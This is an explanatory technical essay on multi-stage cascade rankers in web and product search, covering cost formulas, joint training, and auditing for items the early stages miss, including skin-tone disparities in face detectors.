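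Chen, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Efficient Cost-Aware Cascade Ranking in Multi-Stage Retrieval* (2017), measure a cascade's cost per starting document. (This is a different Chen from the one with the spam filter.) For each stage, they multiply the number of documents that enter by the total unit cost of the stage's features. They add up the stages and divide by the number of documents at the start:

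cost = (*N*₁ × *C*₁ + *N*₂ × *C*₂ + … + *N*ₖ × *C*ₖ) / *N*₁

*N*ᵢ is the number of documents entering stage *i*, and *C*ᵢ is the amount of computation needed to produce that stage's features for one document. The face detector's formula for the average window works the same way but uses passing rates instead of document counts.

One of their two datasets is GOV2, a collection of US government web pages, from which they took the top 5,000 BM25 results for each query. They measure the computation each feature needs relative to the least demanding one, which is set to 1. On this scale, a fixed property of a page takes 500, a score based on single query words takes 2,000, and a score based on pairs of words takes 8,000. In a hypothetical cascade, the first stage passes on 1,000 documents and the second passes on 100.

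| Stage | Documents entering | Features computed | Unit cost | Cost per starting document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | BM25 score, one page property | 501 | 501 |
| 2 | 1,000 | Five single-word scores | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 100 | Two word-pair scores | 16,000 | 320 |
| Total | | | 26,501 | 2,821 |

Computing every feature for every document would take 26,501 units of computation, and the cascade uses about 11 percent of that. The third stage has the most computationally demanding features but adds the least to the total. A single-word score adds 2,000 units if the first stage computes it, 400 if the second does and only 40 if the third does, because the first stage processes every document and later stages process fewer.

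But later stages can reuse a result that an earlier stage has computed. Chen and colleagues assume that this reuse takes no extra computation, though their formula doesn't show it. *Joint Optimization of Cascade Ranking Models* (Gallagher, Chen and colleagues, 2019) includes the assumption in its formula by counting a feature only in the first stage that uses it. A single-word score used in all three stages then takes 2,000 units of computation, compared with 2,440 if each stage recomputed it. Moving a score from the second stage to the first adds 1,600 units but lets the first stage use it too.

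The formula is less accurate for features that depend only on the query, such as how rare its words are. These make up 306 of the 425 GOV2 features. The engine computes each one once per query, so Chen and colleagues divide the computing time among all the documents. But if only the third stage uses such a feature, the formula includes the shares of only 100 documents instead of all 5,000, even though the engine has done the same work.

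### Adding one feature at a time

The 2011 cascade ranking model of Wang and colleagues takes running time into account during training. It builds on AdaRank, a relative of AdaBoost that gives more weight to queries the current ranking handles badly. In each round, AdaRank adds the feature that helps most on the weighted queries. The 2011 model weighs that gain against the feature's running time, so it can choose a feature that helps a little and takes almost no time over one that helps more but is much slower.

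Each round adds a stage with a single new feature. The stage drops some documents, then reorders the rest. Each document's score accumulates across stages, so features computed early still affect the final score, as in a soft cascade.

The documentation for the software used in the experiments, *A Hadoop toolkit for web-scale information retrieval research*, lists the NDCG scores on three web collections. Feature pruning, an earlier method, saves time by dropping features for all documents.

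| Collection | Simple word-based ranking | AdaRank | Feature pruning | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT10g | 0.341 | 0.355 | 0.349 | 0.356 |
| GOV2 | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.474 |
| ClueWeb09 | 0.275 | 0.309 | 0.297 | 0.306 |

The cascade ranked about as well as AdaRank, which ignores running time. Each row is based on only 25 to 75 queries, so the differences of a few thousandths are probably not meaningful.

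The model has two weaknesses that mattered more as search engines moved to decision trees. Chen and colleagues point out that it can't use boosted trees such as LambdaMART, which rank better than sums of single features. Gallagher and colleagues note that it prunes by score thresholds, which don't fix the number of documents kept, so a stage may receive more or fewer than planned. Wang's thesis, *Learning to Efficiently Rank*, presents a later version that returns results within a time limit by cutting both documents and features.

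### Putting a price on every feature

The 2017 method starts from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If a weight is 0.001, the feature hardly affects the ranking, but the engine still has to compute it in full. The training program should therefore either use a feature properly or set its weight to exactly zero. Chen and colleagues encourage this by minimising

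ranking error + λ × (*c*₁ × |*w*₁| + *c*₂ × |*w*₂| + …)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of feature *i* and *c*ᵢ is its cost. A more common penalty uses the square of each weight, but its pull fades as the weight shrinks, so small weights survive. The pull of an absolute value stays the same all the way down to zero. It is also proportional to the cost, so at the GOV2 prices, the penalty on a single-word score is 2,000 times as strong as the penalty on the BM25 score.

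The constant λ sets how much ranking quality the program gives up to save computation. It is highest for the first stage, which keeps only a few features that take little computation or are very useful, and lower for each later stage. In the paper's best cascade for a Yahoo dataset, λ was 5,000 in the first stage, 800 in the second and 300 in the third. The selected features can be used directly in the linear model or to train a new tree model on them alone.

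The number of stages, the cutoffs and the values of λ still have to be chosen, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Chen and colleagues sampled combinations at random and kept those that did best on validation data. In their main experiments, they did this only for λ and fixed everything else. Except for the 2011 one, the GOV2 cascades in the next table have three stages, with cutoffs of 1,000 and 100.

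| Ranker | Cost | NDCG, top 10 | NDCG, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | – | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| 2011 cascade | 1,249 | 0.418 | 0.413 |
| Linear cascade, best value for cost first | 11 | 0.432 | 0.429 |
| Linear cascade, any feature in any stage | 4,717 | 0.444 | 0.451 |
| The same with a larger budget | 145,693 | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| LambdaMART with all features | 213,482 | 0.469 | 0.459 |

The linear cascade in the fourth row uses about 2 percent as much computation as the full model and comes within 0.01 of its NDCG for the top 20 results. The gap grows to 0.025 for the top 10, which are the results most searchers look at.

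Even more surprisingly, the cascade with a budget of 11 closed more than half of the gap between BM25 and the full model. That budget is just about enough to compute the BM25 score of every document and one page property for the last hundred. The cascade's first stage could choose only from the top third of features, ranked by importance divided by the computation they require. Using thirty times as much computation as the 4,717 cascade brought no improvement over it.

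In a further experiment, the random search also chose the number of stages and the cutoffs. It tried more than 200 cascades of each length, and the table shows the best of each length on validation data.

| Stages | Cutoffs | Cost | NDCG, top 10 | NDCG, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 18,297 | 0.451 | 0.448 |
| 3 | 2,500 and 700 | 110,472 | 0.449 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 3,000, 2,000 and 700 | 106,465 | 0.445 | 0.444 |
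| 5 | 2,000, 800, 500 and 80 | 80,612 | 0.434 | 0.441 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that three stages gave the best trade-off. These winners don't really support that, since the two-stage cascade did about as well with a sixth of the computation. None of the four clearly beat the fixed cutoffs either. The selection rule probably explains why the winners used so much computation. It picked the cascade with the best NDCG among those that used less than half as much computation as the full model, so savings beyond that didn't count.

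### Why the savings were smaller on Yahoo's data

On the Yahoo dataset, the best cascade used 31 percent as much computation as the full LambdaMART model, and its NDCG for the top 10 results was 0.735, compared with 0.777 for the full model. Cutting computation to about a tenth lowered the score to 0.718. The 2011 cascade used less than 1 percent and scored 0.651.

The results probably differ from those on GOV2 mainly because Yahoo's lists are shorter. Yahoo's data has about 24 documents per query, and the cutoffs were 20 and 10. Delaying a feature until the last stage therefore saves a little over half of its computation on an average list, compared with 98 percent on GOV2. To save more, a cascade has to leave features out altogether, which hurts the ranking. When Gallagher and colleagues later ran the 2017 method on the same data, it used 356 of the 519 features, while a full model used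 501.

The division also depends on how much computation each feature requires. Yahoo's features take between 1 and 200 units each, and GOV2's take between 1 and 8,000. On GOV2, 107 single-word scores account for 86 percent of the computation needed for all the features. Many of these scores presumably measure much the same thing, so a cascade can drop most of them and lose little.

The cascade also had less to lose on GOV2. A standard formula that uses no machine learning and rewards pages where the query words appear close together already scored 0.435 for the top 20, against 0.459 for the full model. GOV2 also has only 150 queries, compared with almost 7,000 in Yahoo's test set, so a difference of 0.008 on GOV2 could easily be chance. The Yahoo cascade may have done slightly worse than it could have because Chen and colleagues reused the tree settings they had tuned for the full model.

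### Training the stages together

The 2017 method trains each stage separately, so the first stage's training doesn't account for the strengths and weaknesses of the later stages. *Model Slicing for Supporting Complex Analytics with Elastic Inference Cost* (2019) shows why this matters with a small example in which seven items are relevant and the second stage always loses items 6 and 7. If the first stage loses items 1 and 2, three relevant items remain at the end. If it instead loses items 1, 6 and 7, four remain despite the extra mistake, because the second stage would have lost items 6 and 7 anyway.

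A hard cutoff makes it difficult to train the stages together. Training usually involves calculating how the final error would change if each weight changed slightly. If a relevant page falls just short of the cutoff, a slightly higher score still leaves it out, so the final error stays the same and the page has no effect on how the weights are adjusted.

Liu and colleagues at Taobao got around this by giving each product a probability of passing each stage. They multiply these probabilities to get a product's chance of reaching a given stage, then add up the chances to estimate how many products will reach it. Multiplying that number by the computation the stage's features require per product gives the stage's expected computation, which they multiply by a constant β and add to the training error. Suppose 1,000 products each have a 30 percent chance of passing the first stage, and the second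 stage computes a relevance score that takes 0.74 units of computation and a neural network score that takes 0.84. The second stage then adds 300 × 1.58 = 474 units. Lowering each product's chance by one percentage point saves about 16 units, so the program can calculate how much computation a small change to the first stage would save.

In live tests with β at 5, the new cascade used 20 percent less processor time than the old two-stage system. A few days before Singles' Day, the engineers tried β at 10. Processor use fell from over 32 percent to about 18 percent, the average delay fell from 33 to 23 milliseconds, and sales stayed the same or rose by up to 1 percent.

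Changing how training weighted clicks and purchases changed the effect on quality but not the computing savings, which stayed at 20 percent. When clicks and purchases had equal weight, the click rate rose by 1.58 percent but orders fell by 1.35 percent. When a purchase had ten times the weight of a click, orders rose by 1.89 percent.

Gallagher and colleagues kept fixed cutoffs and smoothed them during training. Let *h* be a document's score in some stage, and κ the score of the last document that makes the cutoff. In place of a yes or no, the document gets a degree of passing:

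gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*h* − κ) / σ))

The constant σ sets how gradual the change is. With σ at 0.2, a document that scores 0.2 above the cutoff counts as 73 percent passed, one 0.2 below it as 27 percent, and one a full point below it as less than 1 percent. Raising the score of a relevant document near the cutoff now lowers the final error slightly, and the program can pass that information back to the first stage through backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks.

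Smoothing also helps when training data is scarce. Hard cutoffs put each document in the training set of only the stage where it drops out, whereas the smoothed gate lets documents near a cutoff help train the stages on both sides.

The next table compares the results on Yahoo's data and on MSLR-WEB10K, a Microsoft dataset with about 120 documents per query, taken from a retired version of Bing. The Microsoft data has no feature costs, so Gallagher and colleagues assigned their own. NDCG is calculated on the top five search results.

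| Ranker | Yahoo cost | Yahoo NDCG | Microsoft cost | Microsoft NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stage, ignores cost | 16,517 | 0.742 | 3,382 | 0.471 |
| Single stage, cost-aware trees | 4,793 | 0.721 | 3,238 | 0.464 |
| 2017 cascade | 4,951 | 0.685 | 2,951 | 0.262 |
| Jointly trained cascade | 4,751 | 0.728 | 1,728 | 0.465 |

The jointly trained cascade did much better than the 2017 one on both datasets, but joint training may not explain most of the improvement. The new cascade also uses trees that take into account how much computation each feature needs, and on Yahoo's short lists, a single stage of these trees achieved most of the improvement. The cascade's clearest gain was on the longer Microsoft lists, where it matched the single stage with about half the computation. The 2017 cascade scored barely above BM25 alone (0.257) on those lists, so it seems to have failed on this data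 and may not be a fair test of separate training. Gallagher and colleagues did not report the obvious control, which is the new cascade with the same trees trained one stage at a time.

Averages also hide some bad results. On at least 510 of the Yahoo queries, the jointly trained cascade ranked the top five results at least 10 percent worse than a simple word-based formula did.

### Does joint training help?

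In *Cost-Efficiency Trade-offs for Neural Cascade Rankers in Web Search* (2025), an Amazon study, Trimbach, Abdallaoui and Missault made a more direct comparison using cascades of two small neural networks. The first network computes only the *n* most important features for every document, and the second computes all the features for the top *k* documents. They trained the two networks both together and separately. In joint training, the program ignores the cutoff when passing errors back to the first network, which is a cruder method than the smoothed gate.

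Separate training ranked about as well as joint training, sometimes slightly better, and was more stable. Trimbach and colleagues suggest that the cutoff may block useful information, or that each network does its job better when trained only for that job. They used separate training for the rest of the study, in which they tried every combination of *n* and *k* on a grid. The table shows the largest saving they listed for each dataset, compared with running the second network on everything.

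| Dataset | Features in first stage | Cutoff | Cost saved | NDCG lost, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 50 of 700 | 17 | 40% | 0.3% |
| MSLR-WEB30K | 30 of 136 | 12 | 16% | 0.6% |
| Istella-S | 30 of 218 | 30 | 58% | 0.3% |

The 16 percent reduction in computation is oddly small. This larger Microsoft dataset has about 123 documents per query, so the second stage computes its extra features for only a tenth of them. The first 30 features must therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the computation needed for all 136, possibly because Trimbach and colleagues chose features by importance without considering how much computation each one takes. They list selection that takes this into account as future work.

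The Microsoft figures are also not quite consistent. A first stage with only 10 features and a cutoff of 15 reportedly reduced computation by 6 percent. Using fewer features can't increase computation, and three more documents out of 123 can add only 2 or 3 percent, so the reduction should have been at least about 14 percent. The other two datasets are better evidence that a simple cascade can greatly reduce computation with almost the same quality.

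*Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network* (2025), a later paper on joint training, argues that earlier methods each solved only half of the problem. Some let the stages learn from one another but trained them for goals that didn't match what the cascade needs. Another trained for recall, which is the purpose of an early stage, but considered only one stage at a time. The paper's method, LCRON, tries to let the stages learn from one another while training them for what the cascade needs.

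Joint training can also damage an early stage. *ResRank* (2026) trains two language models together, one to retrieve passages and one to re-rank them. If the training rewards only the final ranking, the first model becomes much worse at finding passages by itself and can no longer serve as the first stage. The paper fixes this by adding a separate training goal for retrieval.

*When Rerankers Work Together* (2026) combines existing components without changing them or training them jointly. To see what each contributes, the paper compares the cascade with its fast stage alone and with its precise stage alone. It also counts how often the cascade keeps evidence that a single stage would have lost, and how often the reverse happens. This is useful for anyone who has to buy the stages ready-made and can't retrain them.

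### How much can later stages reuse?

The 2019 cascades saved work by reusing features across stages. In the Microsoft data cascade that needed the least computation, the four stages used 70, 105, 106 and 127 features, for a total of 408. Only 128 of these were distinct, so the engine had to compute less than a third of that total. The first stage had already computed more than half of the 128.

Gallagher and colleagues tried three ways of setting a document's final score: using the last stage's score alone, adding up the scores from every stage, and taking the highest score. The last score alone did as well as the sum, or nearly so, and produced a cascade that needed less computation on both datasets. An earlier stage's score may add little when the later stage already has the earlier features, unlike in a soft cascade, where each step adds only one small vote.

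*Optimizing Compound Retrieval Systems* (2025) treats the ordinary cascade as one kind of system that combines several ranking models. A more general system could choose which models to run on which documents and how to combine their outputs.

Reusing an earlier stage's computation is harder with language models, because a second model normally rereads the whole text. In *ResRank*, the retrieval model compresses the passages, so the re-ranker has much less to read. Google DeepMind's probes take reuse further by reading activations that the main model computes anyway.

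## How can one find what the early stages wrongly discarded?

A cascade's false alarms are easy to find because somebody usually looks at the items it accepts. A photographer can see when a camera has drawn a box around a doorknob, but a missed face is somewhere among tens of thousands of rejected windows that nobody will check. A relevant page dropped by a search engine's first stage is just as hard to notice. The later stages never score it and the searcher never sees it, so the click logs contain nothing about it.

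Ordinary records can therefore look excellent while the cascade misses most of what it should find. Suppose it accepts 1,000 items and 950 of them are true positives. The records look the same whether it wrongly rejected 50 positives, for a detection rate of 95 percent, or 9,050, for a rate of 9.5 percent. Telling these cases apart requires a second judgment on items the cascade rejected.

### Faces that detectors miss

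Face detection researchers find missed faces by comparing the detector's results with labels from people who mark every face in a set of photographs, regardless of whether the detector found it. Checking rejected windows at random would be impractical. At a setting that produced 65 false detections, the Viola–Jones detector missed about 40 of the 507 faces in the MIT+CMU photographs. If each of those faces appeared in twenty windows, an inspector would have to check more than 90,000 rejected windows, on average, to find one containing a face.

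Viola and Jones's detector also missed some kinds of faces more often than others. They trained it on upright, frontal faces and observed informally that it became unreliable when a head tilted sideways by more than about 15 degrees or turned toward profile by more than about 45. Covered eyes and strong backlighting also caused misses, but a covered mouth usually did not. A lighting correction that ignores extreme pixel values helped with backlit faces, but it needed far more computation because it is hard to calculate using the integral image.

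The detector misses the same kind of face again and again, so an overall detection rate of 92 percent can hide a group of people whom it hardly ever finds.

Cook, Cuffney and colleagues came across such a case while testing two kiosks that photograph travellers (*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, 2025). Each of 624 volunteers used both. The first kiosk failed to get a usable picture of 2 people, and the second failed to do so for 44. The second kiosk used Viola–Jones-type face and eye cascades from OpenCV, a free software library.

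To find out whether the detector was to blame, Cook and colleagues ran three free detectors on the first kiosk's pictures. They did not use the second kiosk's pictures, because the people it had failed to capture were not a random selection. They call a collection that leaves out such people "sanitized", and a filter will always look good when tested on items that have already passed it.

They also ran the detectors on portraits taken under controlled conditions, with a grey background and no glasses or hats. The last two columns of the table come from a statistical model of the kiosk results that holds other factors constant.

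| Detector | Missed, kiosk pictures | Missed, portraits | Estimate for lightest skin | Estimate for darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV cascade | 8.36% | 0.32% | 0.28% | 24.34% |
| Dlib (a single classifier using edge directions) | 4.02% | 0% | 0.32% | 5.91% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The estimate of 24 percent is rough, with a standard error of about 8 points, but the difference between light and dark skin is far too large to be due to chance. Skin lightness, which Cook and colleagues measured with an instrument, predicted misses better than self-reported race did. Glasses also raised the cascade's estimated miss rate, from 1.8 to 11.9 percent. Nobody had caught the problem earlier, perhaps because the same cascade missed only 2 of 624 people in the portraits.

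Other kinds of detector have similar gaps, so the cascade design can't be the only cause. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022), in *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, tested MTCNN, a cascade of three small neural networks, alongside detectors that process the image in a single pass. The standard deviation of accuracy across skin tones was 8.4 percentage points for MTCNN, compared with 7.0 for RetinaFace and 5.9 for BlazeFace, both single-pass detectors. MTCNN found 66 percent of frontal faces but only 36 percent of those in profile, while RetinaFace found 82 and 76 percent.

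These figures are not very precise. The test set had only 288 faces, and a detection counted only if its box overlapped enough with a hand-drawn one. Mittal and colleagues found that the hand-drawn boxes were loose and that some detectors drew tight ones, so some good detections were counted as misses.

In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) found that YOLOv5, another single-pass detector, had lower recall for faces that a single annotator perceived as Black than for those perceived as Asian, Indian or White. When trained without Black faces, the detector found 83.5 percent of them, compared with about 86 percent when trained without Asian or Indian faces instead. Better training data would therefore probably help, but it would not close the gap.

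Commercial detectors also made more errors on people with darker skin. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested them on deliberately degraded pictures and measured an error rate of 8.5 percent for people with lighter skin and 9.7 percent for people with darker skin. A later version of the study, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), found significantly worse results for darker skin with every model it tested.

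The pattern is less regular when studies divide people more finely. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, RetinaFace did worst on a group of men with African ancestry, but MTCNN did best on a group of women with African ancestry and worst on a group of men with European ancestry. One reason RetinaFace did worse on men was baldness, which few people would think to check. A designer therefore has to test the detector being used on the kind of pictures it will receive.

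### How much can a search filter lose?

Search researchers can measure a filter's recall if people have labelled the relevant documents for each test query. But labels are expensive, and low recall does no harm if the filter keeps good substitutes for the documents it discards.

Overlap between two filters can be measured without labels. It is the number of documents that both filters pass, divided by the number that at least one passes. If each filter passes 1,000 documents and 800 are the same, the overlap is 800 / 1,200, or 0.67. The measure works badly when one filter passes far fewer documents than the other. If one filter passes 1,000 documents and the other passes only 100 of those, the overlap is just 0.1, even if those 100 include everything that would have reached the first page of results.

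Clarke and colleagues use a method by Tan and Clarke to measure how much the filter could harm the final results. They take the list that the final ranker produces without the filter and delete the documents that the filter would have dropped. They then assume the worst case, in which every deleted document was relevant and no remaining one is. The resulting drop in the score is the largest that the filter could have caused.

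The method needs a score that doesn't depend on documents outside the list. NDCG is unsuitable because it divides by the best possible score, so Clarke and colleagues mainly use rank-biased precision. This assumes a reader who looks at the first result and then, after each result, continues to the next with probability *p*. The score is

RBP = (1 − *p*) × (*r*₁ + *r*₂ × *p* + *r*₃ × *p*² + …)

where *r*ᵢ is 1 if the result at rank *i* is relevant and 0 otherwise. With *p* at 0.8, a relevant result adds 0.2 at rank one, 0.16 at rank two, 0.128 at rank three and only 0.027 at rank ten.

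Suppose the filter loses only the second result. If that result was relevant and nothing below it was, the score falls by 0.16. If the third result was relevant too, it moves up to second place and adds 0.16 instead of 0.128, so the score falls by 0.128. The loss can't exceed 0.16, whichever results are relevant.

When a filter drops several documents, the score can fall by at most the sum of their values. In an example from Clarke and colleagues, the filter drops the documents at ranks 4, 7 and 12, so the maximum loss is 0.102 + 0.052 + 0.017, or about 0.17.

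To test whether this bound reflects real losses, Clarke and colleagues compared it with scores based on human labels. They used 50 queries and 31 filters, each with nine cutoffs from 20 to 10,000, and set *p* to 0.95 to represent a more patient reader. Filters with higher bounds had lower scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is −1 when two orderings are exact opposites) was −0.93 with average precision, a measure that also counts relevant documents far down the list. This means that in about 97 percent of pairs, the filter with the lower bound had the better score. The correlation was −0.88 with rank-biased precision and −0.84 with NDCG for the top 20. Filters with bounds below 0.15 lost little or no average precision.

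The bound was less informative for a second set of 50 queries with a different final ranker. The correlation with average precision was −0.80, and the bound never fell much below 0.2, even though the best filters improved the measured results.

The method's main weakness is that it takes the final ranker's list as the standard. A filter can drop a good page that the ranker underrates while barely changing its bound. If the ranker overrates a bad page, removing that page improves the results but worsens the filter's bound. Zhang and Viola's pruning rule for face detectors has a similar limitation, since it protects only the faces that the full classifier would accept.

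In return, the method works on any query. Clarke and colleagues applied it to 40,000 of them, far more than anyone could label. With 1,000 candidates chosen by BM25, the typical bound was about 0.2. For *buying first home*, the query on which BM25 had failed completely, the bound was 1 even with 10,000 candidates. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a search engine could monitor the bound and switch to another filter or a larger candidate set when it gets too high. The engine would have to run the final ranker on many more documents, so it could probably check only a sample of queries.

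### Labels that come from the survivors

Human labeling can miss the same items as the filters it is supposed to test. Nobody can read a whole web collection for every test query, so researchers use pooling. They collect the top results of several search systems, perhaps the first 100 from each, and people judge only those. Researchers then usually count every unjudged document as irrelevant.

Suppose a query has 100 relevant documents and the pool of judged documents contains 60 of them. A new filter keeps 54 of those 60, but only 6 of the 40 outside the pool. Its measured recall is 54 / 60, or 90 percent, while its true recall is 60 percent. The error is largest when the new filter resembles the systems that supplied the pool, because they all miss the same documents. A filter that works differently can look worse than it is, because measured recall leaves out the relevant documents it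 finds outside the pool.

These gaps also affect training. A ranker needs irrelevant examples as well as relevant ones, and developers usually take them from the unlabelled passages that an earlier stage ranks highly. Cai, Ai and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* that this can make the ranker worse when the earlier stage improves. On MS MARCO, a large collection of questions with very few labelled passages for each, a neural retriever called RepBERT had 15 percent better recall than BM25. But a ranker trained with RepBERT's passages as irrelevant examples did 9 percent worse than one trained with BM25's. The better retriever finds more relevant passages that nobody has labelled, and using them as irrelevant examples teaches the ranker to reject good answers.

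Cai and colleagues correct for this by estimating each passage's chance of having entered the pool. A labelled passage with a one-in-five chance counts five times as much in training as one that was certain to enter, because it also represents similar passages that the pool missed. An unlabelled passage counts more as an irrelevant example if it was more likely to be in the pool, because the annotators are then more likely to have seen it and passed it over. The dataset doesn't record which passages the annotators saw, so Cai and colleagues train a second model alongside the ranker to estimate these chances.

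A more direct solution is to fix the labels. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, did this with a cascade of two language models. GPT-4o-mini looked for relevant passages among those marked irrelevant, and the more expensive GPT-4o checked what it found. Of 485,823 MS MARCO training examples, the first model flagged 391,965 and the second confirmed 326,301, about two-thirds of the total, though the figure in the paper's text is 56 percent. Retraining two retrievers on the corrected labels raised their average NDCG on 16 test sets from 0.508 to 0.515 for one and from 0.504 to 0.518 for the other. Correcting the labels worked better than deleting the wrong ones.

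This remedy has the same weakness, because GPT-4o never saw the examples that GPT-4o-mini had cleared and so could not correct any mistakes among them. However, Thakur and colleagues compared both models with human judges on 670 random pairs and found that GPT-4o agreed with people much more often than GPT-4o-mini did.

Even with perfect labels, a ranker has to train on the right mix of documents. *RepBERT* (2020), the paper that introduced the neural retriever, warns that a ranker trained on BM25's candidates may do badly on another retriever's candidates, which can be very different. *Rethink Training of BERT Rerankers in Multi-Stage Retrieval Pipeline* (2021) recommends taking a ranker's irrelevant training examples from the top results of the retriever it will follow. Viola and Jones did much the same when they trained each stage on the non-faces that earlier stages had let through.

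An early stage needs a much broader mix of training data than later stages, because it has to score items that will never reach them. *Rethinking the Role of Pre-ranking in Large-scale E-Commerce Searching System* (2023) reports that an early ranker trained only on products that shoppers had seen gave unreliable scores to most other products and passed many poor ones to the next stage. Adding unseen candidates to the training data improved both the selection and sales.

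It is less clear how to label those unseen products. Treating them all as irrelevant underrates them, a problem raised in both *Rethinking Large-scale Pre-ranking System* (2023) and *UniScale* (2026). *On Ranking Consistency of Pre-ranking Stage* (2022) suggests sampling evenly from all the candidates and using the later ranker's scores as labels. But if the later ranker was itself trained only on products that shoppers saw, its scores for the rest are not very trustworthy. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) borrows a method from economics that first models how the system selects documents, then corrects the ranker for that selection.

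### Auditing the rejects

The simplest check is to have a person judge a random sample of the rejected items. This requires no pool or trusted ranker, but a small sample provides weaker evidence than one might expect.

Suppose a cascade has rejected a million items, and a reviewer checks 300 of them and finds no misses. If a share *q* of the rejects were misses, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *q* is about 1 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the audit therefore shows only that no more than about 1 percent of the rejects are misses, which could still be 10,000 items. As a rule of thumb, finding no misses in *n* items gives an upper limit of about 3 / *n* on the share of misses at this confidence level.

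How serious 10,000 misses would be depends on how many positives the cascade kept. If it kept a million, the detection rate is at least 99 percent. If it kept 1,000, the detection rate could be as low as 9 percent. To show that the rate is at least 90 percent in the second case, the reviewer would have to rule out more than 111 misses in a million, which takes a sample of about 27,000 discarded items with no misses. Audits are hardest when positives are rarest, which is also when one-sided cascades save the most.

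The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every miss. If the reviewer overlooks a fifth of them, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.25 percent. The limit is much higher for a small group. If only 30 of the 300 items come from people with dark skin, for example, a clean result is consistent with a miss rate of almost 10 percent in that group.

An auditor can find more misses with the same effort by concentrating on borderline items, which scored just below the threshold. To estimate the total number of misses, the auditor then has to weight each miss found by the number of items it represents. In the following example, 50,000 of the million rejects are borderline.

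| Rejected items | Number | Checked | Each one represents | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 50,000 | 200 | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| All others | 950,000 | 100 | 9,500 | 0 | 0 |

Without the weights, an auditor who found 4 misses in 300 would estimate a total of about 13,000. If the true number is 1,000, an even sample of 300 would contain 0.3 misses on average, so the auditor would usually find none and learn nothing about what goes wrong. Cai and colleagues use the same weighting to correct for passages that had little chance of entering the pool.

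The disadvantage is that the sample now provides less information about the other items. If a hundred of them are checked and none is a miss, the miss rate could still be about 3 percent, which would mean 28,000 misses. The other items may well include systematic misses, because a face with covered eyes can fail the first stage by a wide margin. It therefore makes sense to check some items from every score range and take extra samples from groups that might be at risk, such as dark pictures or people with glasses.

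If real examples are too scarce, a designer can make artificial ones. *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018) tested commercial face detectors on simulated faces, using a search method that chooses new faces based on earlier results. The detectors failed more often on faces with darker skin and, to a lesser extent, on older faces. This kind of search can show which faces a detector misses, but not how many it will miss in use, because that depends on which faces it is given.

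### When the incoming data change

An audit is valid only for data like the data it sampled. The OpenCV cascade's miss rate rose 26-fold when Cook and colleagues ran the same detector on kiosk pictures instead of portraits.

Mitra and colleagues studied how such changes affect a cascade with a two-sided exit, where a miss occurs when the small model's answer is wrong but its confidence is high enough for the cascade to accept it. They trained a small and a large image classifier on clean pictures from the standard collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 categories. Without changing the confidence threshold, they tested the cascade on pictures with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions at five levels of severity. In a separate test, they used 30-frame sequences in which the picture gradually got worse.

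The cascade classified 92.2 percent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 94.1 percent for the large model alone. Noise lowered the cascade's accuracy to between 58 and 38 percent, depending on severity. One cause was that the small model got worse at selecting which pictures to pass on. Mitra and colleagues measure this with a score that is 1 for ideal selection and 0 for random selection, and noise lowered it from 0.69 to 0.35. At the mildest noise level, the large model alone still classified 84 percent of the pictures correctly, but in the cascade many pictures never reached it.

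Those figures are not fully consistent. At the mildest noise level, the small model alone reportedly got 67 percent right, so a cascade that chooses between the two models better than chance should not score as low as 58 percent. The drop in how well the cascade chooses is probably more reliable than the exact accuracy.

Severe noise caused a different failure on CIFAR-100. Both models fell below 10 percent accuracy, so it no longer mattered which pictures the small model passed to the large one.

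The gradual changes did less damage to accuracy, but they would be harder to notice.

| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, gradual change | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the large model | 50.5% | 34–39% | 78.7% | 59–62% |
| Correct answers | 92.2% | 80–85% | 74.4% | 51–59% |

The small model passed fewer inputs to the larger model when it should have passed more. The cascade's answers also changed less from one frame to the next, by up to 67 percent for weather effects on CIFAR-10. An operator who watched only the computing bill and the stability of the answers would have thought the system was improving.

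A falling escalation rate is therefore as much a reason for a new audit as a rising one. The operator can also send a small random share of the confident cases to the large model and track how often the two models disagree. This would probably have exposed the failure on CIFAR-10, where the large model was still much better than the small one. It would help less on CIFAR-100 with severe noise, because when both models are usually wrong, their disagreement doesn't show which one is right. The operator would need fresh human labels to find out how bad the answers had become.

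## Why did face detection move away from cascades, and is search doing the same?

Simple features made the Viola–Jones cascade fast, but they work poorly on faces that are turned away, grimacing or in deep shadow. In *A Convolutional Neural Network Cascade for Face Detection*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2015) replaced them with small neural networks that learn their own features. (This is a different Li from the one who tested the JEV judge.) The team kept the cascade because they thought that scanning a full image at several scales with a deep network was "not a practical solution". Within two years, other researchers were scanning whole images with one network.

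### Cascades of neural networks

Later papers call the 2015 detector CascadeCNN. Its three classifying networks process windows 12, 24 and 48 pixels across, and the second and third receive only the windows that the previous one accepted. After each one, another network adjusts the surviving windows, choosing from 45 combinations of shift and resizing. The table gives averages for FDDB, a set of 2,845 news photographs with 5,171 faces.

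| After this step | Windows per image | Faces still covered |
|---|---|---|
| Initial scan | 5,342 | 95.9% |
| 12-pixel network | 427 | 93.9% |
| First adjustment | 389 | 94.8% |
| 24-pixel network | 60.5 | 88.8% |
| Second adjustment | 53.6 | 89.0% |
| 48-pixel network | 33.3 | 85.8% |
| Merging of overlaps | 3.6 | 82.1% |
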